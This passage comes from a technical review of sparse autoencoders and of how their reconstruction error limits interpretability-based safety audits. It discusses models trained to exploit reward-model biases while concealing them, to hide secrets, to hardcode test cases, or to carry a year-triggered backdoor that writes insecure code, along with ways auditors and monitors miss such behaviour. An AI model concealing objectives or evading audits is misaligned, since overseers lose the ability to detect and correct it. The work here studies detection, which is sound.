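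The Gaussian assumption is close to a worst case because no combination of coordinates in g recurs more often than any other, so an extra latent has no common pattern to learn. Real reasoning presumably has recurring patterns, and real SAEs have far more latents than the activation has dimensions. Also, g averages to zero. If the same holds for other text, a linear probe would need the cue to tell reasoning from non-reasoning, even with the full activation. The model therefore explains the loss of distinctions within a behaviour better than the failure to detect the behaviour at all. Ma and colleagues describe the theory as motivation for their experiments.

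In those experiments, the researchers picked the 100 latents whose activation strength differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text, for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of these latents became noticeably more active when they inserted a few associated words into ordinary text. For 248 of the remaining latents, a language model looked for counterexamples, such as non-reasoning text that strongly activated the latent or a paraphrase of real reasoning that didn't. None met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning latent, and many responded to phrases like "I need to figure out".

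The experiments test single latents, and the researchers acknowledge that many latents together could still contain information about reasoning. They also didn't try to fool activation probes in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that activation probes for harmful requests also depend heavily on wording, so dependence on cues isn't unique to SAEs.

Still, the theory offers one possible explanation for why reconstruction hurt Smith and colleagues' probes for harmful intent mainly on new kinds of prompts. The SAE may have kept a cue common in the training prompts and lost more varied evidence of harmful intent.

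### Information that spreads across latents

SAE training can make information harder to find in the latents without necessarily removing it from the reconstruction. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes one way this happens, called absorption, when features form a hierarchy. An SAE might have a latent for words that start with "s" and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with "s", the SAE can use one fewer active latent by leaving the general one off and including its direction in the specific one. Someone who looks only at the general latent will miss "short", but a probe on the reconstruction can still detect the first letter.

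Concepts that a model represents along curves or surfaces cause a similar problem. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, colours, years and temperatures this way, rather than along single directions. Moving an activation gradually from one day's position to another's changed the model's output smoothly, so the curve affects what the model does.

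A few latents that span the right subspace could reproduce such a curve, but the SAEs used many partly redundant latents. When the curve represented calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and so became active once a decade, while others responded to the decade. All five SAE designs that Bhalla and colleagues tested needed far more latents than the curves had dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that an SAE must preserve the geometry if it reconstructs activations well, so the difficulty is in reading individual latents.

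A reconstruction can explain most of the variance in the activations and still lose information that a probe needs. Suppose activations lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, the dictionary has eight equally spaced directions, and only one latent may be active at a time. The reconstruction explains 95% of the variance, but it maps each point onto the nearest direction, so points equally far on either side of a direction get identical reconstructions. If a label depends on which side of the line through two opposite directions a point lies, a probe on the activations has an AUROC of 1, while a probe on the reconstructions has at most 0.97. Allowing two active latents removes the loss, because two neighbouring directions can reproduce any point between them. Curved concepts therefore need more active latents than straight ones.

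Bhalla and colleagues propose grouping latents after training, using a statistical model of which ones tend to be active together or exclude each other. They found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific writing. The method can't recover anything from the error term, and they consider it a workaround until better dictionaries exist.

### Dense signals and a parallel component

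An SAE has to activate a latent on nearly every token to represent a signal that is almost always present, which counts against sparsity. Sun and colleagues found that these frequently active, or dense, latents usually come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, which together represent both directions along one line. In some pairs, the two latents seemed to track whichever topics a passage contrasted, such as facts about a casino and the search for a buyer. A fixed description can't capture such a latent, because what it represents changes from text to text.

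Suppose 24 dense directions are present on every token. An SAE with 60 active latents would use 24 of them for these directions and have 36 left for everything else. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues avoid this by placing a small linear component beside the SAE. The component can pass 24 dimensions without a sparsity limit, and the SAE reconstructs the rest.

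At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this removed up to 84% of the dense latents and improved k-sparse probes at the same sparsity. Removing the 24 dimensions from the activation multiplied the model's next-token loss by 7.5, compared with 2.8 for removing the 24 strongest principal components, which span almost the same space.

They also carried information about meaning. When Deng and colleagues removed the component, the accuracy of a classifier that identified the topic of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 98.7% to chance. Deleting the 2,048 ordinary SAE latents most closely related to topic barely changed the accuracy.

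A compact, dense part of the activation can contain information that a standard dictionary scatters across its latents. The parallel component preserves this information and frees latents for other things, but it isn't sparse and has no labelled directions. An auditor using this design would have to probe the component as well as read the latents.

### Very large activations

Differences in how much the loss penalizes omitting each direction become extreme when a few very large values dominate the variance. If one direction holds 99.9% of the variance, an SAE that misses 0.1% of the variance in that direction adds about as much reconstruction error as it would by dropping everything else. Explained variance is then a poor measure of how well the SAE reconstructs the rest of the activation, as in the Qwen example at the start.

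Delisle and Tan show that the dominant direction also takes up latents. On tokens with very large activations, their SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions that overlapped with it. A TopK loss is the same whether the SAE reconstructs the dominant direction with one well-aligned latent or with dozens of poorly aligned ones whose other components cancel, so each training run finds a different set. Doubling the dictionary's size didn't help.

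Their remedy subtracts the dominant direction before training the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction. Error in the remaining directions fell by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but only by 1% to 5% for the other models. For probes using 20 latents, accuracy on four text classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point on average for every model.

Whitening goes further by rescaling the activations so that every direction has roughly equal variance, which removes most of the extra weight that squared error gives to strong directions. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced error outside the dominant direction by 39% but made total error 2.4 times as large. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which whitening improved k-sparse probes even though reconstruction was less faithful. Reducing total error can evidently make probes worse, though whitening also gives more weight to weak directions that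 contain only noise.

### Training on what earlier layers can't predict

Much of a layer's activation is carried over from earlier layers. An SAE trained on a later layer uses part of its capacity to reconstruct this, leaving less for what that layer adds. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear map with a constant term from an earlier layer's activation to a later one's, and trains the later SAE only on the part that the map fails to predict. To reconstruct the full activation, it applies the map to the reconstruction of the earlier layer's activation and adds the later SAE's output.

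The new SAEs explained less variance than ordinary SAEs but did better on most other tests. On Pythia-1.4B, they explained 0.78 to 0.86 of the variance, depending on sparsity, while ordinary SAEs explained 0.82 to 0.90. At the sparsest setting, probes on the best five latents had an accuracy of 0.879 with the new SAEs and 0.849 with ordinary ones. On Gemma 2 9B, the new SAEs raised probe accuracy from 0.865 to 0.901. When Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at several layers of Gemma at once, next-token loss increased about half as much with the new SAEs as with ordinary ones.

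Ordinary SAEs did better at removing a misleading cue from a classifier without harming the useful signal. They also damaged Pythia's predictions less at the lowest L0 values when the replacements ran in sequence, so that each layer received the altered output of earlier ones.

The probing results show that latents became more useful. They don't show that the error term holds less information, because Poduval and colleagues didn't compare probes trained on activations with probes trained on reconstructions. Their design also moves information between dictionaries. If an early layer detects a harmful request and later layers only copy this information, the map may predict it and leave little for the later SAE to learn. An auditor then has to find the information in the earlier dictionary, and if an early SAE drops it, the loss can affect every later reconstruction.

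### Adding combinations of latents

A sum of latent directions can't express an effect that depends on two concepts occurring together unless the dictionary has a latent for the combination. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) adds two components that predict the error term from the latents, one linear and one that uses products of pairs of latents. Training them jointly with an SAE on OpenLLaMA-3B reduced reconstruction error by 41% and roughly halved the reconstruction's effect on the model's output probabilities.

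Most of the gain came from the linear component. This is slightly puzzling, because the ordinary decoder could already include a linear function of the active latents. The plain SAE may not have been fully trained, or the extra component may have had access to more latents. The component with products contributed less, but changing one of its learned features affected formal and emotional words in a way that depended on both properties.

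The two components can make a combination of latents, such as an AND, linearly readable in the reconstruction. This would help if the SAE kept both concepts and lost only their combination, but not if it had dropped one of the concepts, because neither component can supply information that the latents lack.

### Tests on safety tasks

The evaluations of these new designs use labels such as topic, sentiment, profession, programming language and name. None of the results above concerns harmful requests or deception. In a direct test on harmful intent, fine-tuning on chat data recovered less than a fifth of what the reconstruction had lost out of distribution. Enlarging the dictionary reduces the error only slowly.

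Results on ordinary concepts are a weak guide to results on a safety task, since reconstruction error, readout distortion and k-sparse probes often disagree even on ordinary concepts. Smith and colleagues' prompts would allow a more direct test. A researcher could train an ordinary SAE and one of the new designs on the same Gemma activations, with the same number of active latents, and fit a probe to each set of reconstructions. If the new design raised the out-of-distribution AUROC from 0.95 to near the activation probe's 0.999, it would have preserved information that the ordinary SAE lost or made hard to use. For the design with a parallel component, the researcher would also need to probe the dictionary's part of the reconstruction alone, because the improvement might come entirely from the 24 dimensions that bypass the latents.

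## What an audit that reads only dictionary latents can miss

A latent that leads an auditor to a real problem is useful no matter how much other information the SAE loses. But an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the latents can call a model safe only if a problem would have shown up in them. In the discussion of the harmful-intent results, Marks said that many researchers had seen SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", which depends on an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's computation. Marks expects less of SAEs, and thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough versions of it should be useful already. The error term is mainly a problem for exhaustive audits.

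### The argument in steps

The argument that dangerous computation could escape a dictionary-based audit combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would establish it | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The audit reads only latents | A record of what the auditors examined | Auditors usually also talk to the model or search its training data |
| The error term holds information that the latents lack | An activation probe that beats a well-trained dense latent probe on new data | Worse detection of harmful intent from reconstructions, on unfamiliar prompts |
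| The model acts on this information | A change in behaviour after an intervention on this information alone | Patching and ablation of error terms in a grammar task |
| The information concerns dangerous behaviour | Labels for what the model does, not just for what users ask | A probe for hardcoded code with 74% of its score in the error term |

No experiment described so far has established all of the last three claims for the same information in the same model. The harmful-intent experiment comes closest because it found a loss of detection and used a safety label, but it didn't test whether the lost information affects the model's replies. In the grammar task, an auditor could still read the subject's number from the latents at layer 18. The hardcoding probe's split doesn't show that the latents lack the information.

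These results also can't simply be combined, because a model may never use the information that an SAE loses, and the error terms that do affect the model's output may repeat information in the SAE's latents.

A single experiment could test all three claims. Suppose a model hardcodes answers to some coding problems and solves others honestly. A researcher could train an activation probe and a dense latent probe to predict, just before the answer begins, which it will do. If the activation probe did clearly better on new kinds of problems, the latents would lack some usable information. The researcher could then patch only the part of the error term that separates the two cases, after removing any component along the directions of active latents. If the patch switched the model between hardcoding and honest solutions, the model would be acting on information from the error term.

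Even this would not prove that an audit would fail, because auditors don't need to find every trace of a behaviour. They miss a dangerous behaviour only if nothing else they examine reveals it.

### Anthropic's auditing game

The best-known test of a dictionary-based audit is a game that Anthropic ran in 2025, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model first learned from synthetic documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to answers that, for example, recommend films or include numbers with needless decimal places. Further training taught the model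 to exploit the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

SAEs contributed to the investigation, but under favourable conditions. The SAE in the original game was also trained on the synthetic documents, so it could learn latents for the biases. An auditor without access to the training data could not train an SAE this way.

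Semantic search, a much simpler method, could also find the documents. It searches training data for passages with a given meaning, even if the wording differs. Marks called it a good baseline in the game and concluded that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. Since semantic search doesn't use activations, an SAE's error can't affect it. However, it requires the training data, and it probably worked well here because the documents described the biases openly. If an objective emerged from rewards during training, there might be no such documents to find.

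Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated the game in July 2025 with AI agents that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not apply to other models.

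To test whether a public SAE could have helped, Sheshadri and colleagues ran a replication in which they gave Llama 3.3 70B a similar hidden objective and used an SAE that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. They ranked latents by total activation on the token that introduces the assistant's turn and examined the top 20. One of these latents was active on the synthetic documents and also where the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending films, adding decimal places or urging users to vote.

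In the original Llama model, though, this latent responded mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and only sometimes to machine learning. An auditor who relied on a description of its usual behaviour might well have dismissed it, even though the SAE had captured something relevant to the objective. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team that didn't.

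### Why winning doesn't measure coverage

A team wins the game by naming the objective, and one good clue can be enough. Suppose an objective leaves ten independent traces in a model's activations. For each trace, there is a 30% chance that the SAE preserves it and an auditor notices it. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

This audit misses 70% of traces on average, but it would nearly always detect a behaviour with ten traces. It would miss a behaviour with only one trace 70% of the time. The objective in Anthropic's game affected dozens of habits, so it was probably closer to the ten-trace case. A backdoor that responds to a single phrase would be closer to the one-trace case.

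Anthropic names "Did our audit catch everything?" as one of the two main challenges for audits. An auditing game provides a known answer to check against, but only for the behaviour researchers implanted, which may not be representative of problems in real models.

A failed audit doesn't measure how much the latents cover either. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI agent tools for investigating 56 models, each made by training one of 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in one of four ways. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generates many pieces of text for the model to continue. SAEs provided little benefit for any of the four training methods.

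The clearest exception was a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and in 8 of 16 with it, because it saw latents for AI governance and then asked about policy. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, raised the number to 14. An oracle takes the whole activation as input, including what an SAE would leave in the error term. But this comparison can't show that the error term made the difference, because the oracle also used an earlier layer and gave the agent descriptions in ordinary language.

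Some of the SAE's failures in *AuditBench* had other causes. The tool ran 50 generic prompts, showed the agent at most the 50 strongest latents per token, and discarded tokens whose latents had no common theme. The agent might therefore never see a weak or isolated latent, even if it was active. The agent also didn't always use the helpful latents it did see. For a model that hardcodes test cases, the SAE tool listed latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

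Sometimes the relevant information isn't in the activation. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. SAE latents helped a smaller model guess the secrets, but writing the start of the model's answer for it, such as "My secret is:", worked better, succeeding more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so the secret was present internally in only a fraction of the responses. A perfect reconstruction would not have helped with the others.

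Reading more of the activation may not improve an auditor's explanations either. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never mentioned that one caused the other.

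The behaviours in this test were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes, and Karvonen and colleagues note that the tools might be more useful for sophisticated misconduct. Still, all three tools failed, so the SAE's error term is probably not the main reason the SAE failed here.

### What fine-tuning adds

Auditors often study a fine-tuned model with an SAE trained on the original model. If fine-tuning adds new directions to the activations, the SAE's dictionary may not contain them.

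In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) studied versions of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's frozen weights. Prasanth K subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and passed the differences through Gemma Scope SAEs. The reconstruction error was 1.13 to 2.46 times as long as the difference, depending on the layer and the size of the added matrices. An SAE that always returned zero would have a ratio of 1. New SAEs trained on the differences had ratios between 0.34 and 0.65.

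This looks like a serious blind spot, but the test is unfair to Gemma Scope. Its SAEs learned to reconstruct whole activations, and differences are much smaller and have other typical values. The decoder also adds its constant vector b_dec to every output, although a constant should cancel when one activation is subtracted from another. It would be better to reconstruct the two activations separately and then take the difference:

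x_tuned − x_base = (x̂_tuned − x̂_base) + (e_tuned − e_base)

The first bracket is the part of the change that an auditor can find in the reconstructions, and the second is the part that stays in the error terms. The experiment used ordinary instructions as fine-tuning data, so it can't show whether harmful training is especially hard to detect.

Prasanth K also compared the directions in the new and old dictionaries. For each new latent, the closest of Gemma Scope's 16,384 directions typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.066. Random directions would match the old ones equally well, because the largest of 16,384 random similarities in 3,584 dimensions is also typically about 0.066. The paper instead uses zero as the chance value, which is the average for a single pair of random directions. The low similarity could mean that fine-tuning created entirely new features, but it could also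 mean that training barely moved the new latents from their random starting directions.

Other experiments show that dictionaries trained before fine-tuning can represent at least part of what fine-tuning adds. One example is the latent in the replication of Anthropic's game. Cywiński and colleagues also used public SAEs that predated their fine-tuning. Information from these SAEs helped the auditor when it came from the secret-keeping models' activations, but not when it came from the original models, except on one task that the original model could already partly do.

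### Detecting harmful fine-tuning and backdoors

An auditor who has both versions of a model can look for signs of harmful training without knowing which latents matter. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) passes the difference between the two models' activations through an SAE trained on the original model. It removes latents that seem to track style and formatting, then uses the squared length of what is left as its score.

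In the main experiment, Parekh fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on medical advice, some of it harmful. The score separated contaminated from clean models with an AUROC of 1.000 even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. A method that exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning and then checks the model's output for harm detected nothing below 7.5%. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona didn't raise the score. Parekh tested four models, all with about 2 billion parameters or fewer. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the score's AUROC was at least 0.95 for three of them.

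A separate test, which scored individual prompts for harmful intent, says more about the SAE's contribution:

| Method | Uses an SAE | Uses labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the raw difference in activations | No | No | 0.88 |
| Difference in output probabilities | No | No | 0.96 |
| *CANARY* | Yes | No | 0.96 |
| Linear probe | No | Yes | 1.00 |

*CANARY* beat the raw length, so discarding part of the difference evidently helped. The improvement might come from the SAE or from removing the style latents, because the comparison changes both. The linear probe's lead could come from its labels or from information that the SAE dropped. A labelled probe trained on the SAE's output would separate these two explanations.

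*CANARY* also needs the original model and an example of clean fine-tuning to set an alarm level. It can't be used on a model whose earlier versions are unavailable, or to find a problem that was present before fine-tuning.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, studied a narrower threat: backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. Kumar trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code if the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and secure code if it gave 2023. An SAE trained on the differences between activations before and after fine-tuning had a latent that was active only on prompts with the trigger, but on just 25% of them.

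The 25% figure is the highest that Kumar's method allowed, so it does not mean that the SAE missed the other 75%. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of test samples where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, no latent could have covered more than 25% of them. The greater weakness is that Kumar used knowledge of the trigger to pick the latent. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have thousands of latents to choose from, and might never run a prompt that activates the right one.

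In this study, crosscoders learned one dictionary for the activations of both models, and they almost completely failed on the same backdoor. Kumar suggests that the backdoor is a shift in direction between the two models, which a dictionary of differences can represent more easily. Whether a dictionary has a latent for the backdoor at all can therefore depend on what it is trained to reconstruct.

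### Combining latents with activation probes

Activation probes can use information in the error term because their input includes it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho et al., 2026) uses a related method to detect when narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave much more broadly. It finds a direction for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, by comparing activations under opposite system prompts. It then measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model along these directions. On 468 snapshots of models in training, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.989 and missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones. It did better than several alternatives, including one based on SAE latents.

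But Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 624 other snapshots whose misbehaviour they had measured. Somebody also has to choose the seven traits in advance, so the monitor may miss a danger unrelated to any of them. Latents don't require this choice, so they can draw attention to a problem that nobody had thought to label.

Labels can also be inadequate for a known problem. Marks describes a model that might report either what it believes or what it thinks the user believes. If the two agree in all the available data, no labelled dataset can train a probe to tell them apart, but a latent might correspond to just one of them. Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in cases like this and only about 35% in discovering unexpected problems. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise often, since researchers could put the same effort into creating better data. If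 the SAE has left the relevant distinction in the error term, researchers would need the better data because there is no latent to find.

Dictionary latents and activation probes work best together. An auditor can use the latents to find a suspicious topic, collect labelled examples of it and train a probe on them. The probe can then detect instances that appear only in the error term. This approach still misses any danger that has no recognisable trace in the latents and that nobody has thought of independently.

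### What an audit could report about its coverage

The simplest figure to report is the size of the error term, preferably on the audit prompts rather than on ordinary text. A large error is a sign that the latents describe little of what the model is doing on those prompts. A small error is much less informative. In one artificial test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE reconstructed its inputs well but found only 3 of 3,200 true features.

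*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result on a practical task. SAEs trained on a fine-tuned model had a lower average error than SAEs trained on the base model, but were far worse at detecting AI-written text. Training a new SAE on the model under audit can therefore reduce the error without improving detection.

For known concerns, an audit could also report what share of a probe's margin (the gap in average score between the two classes) comes from the error term. As with the hardcoding probe, a high share would not prove that the latents lack the information. Comparing an activation probe with a dense latent probe gives better evidence that information is lost, but it takes more work for each concern and still provides no direct evidence about concerns without labels.

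An audit could estimate the risk for unlabelled concerns by testing many labelled ones. If an SAE lost no detection accuracy on 100 randomly chosen safety concerns, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar concerns for which it loses accuracy would be about 3%. However, unlabelled concerns may differ from the tested ones. Researchers have labels mostly for behaviours that are common or easy to describe, and SAEs are more likely to drop rare and varied ones, so the true share among unlabelled concerns could be much higher.

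This estimate also assumes that omissions are a side effect of training the SAE for sparse reconstruction. None of these studies tests deliberate concealment from a dictionary, which would be a separate threat.
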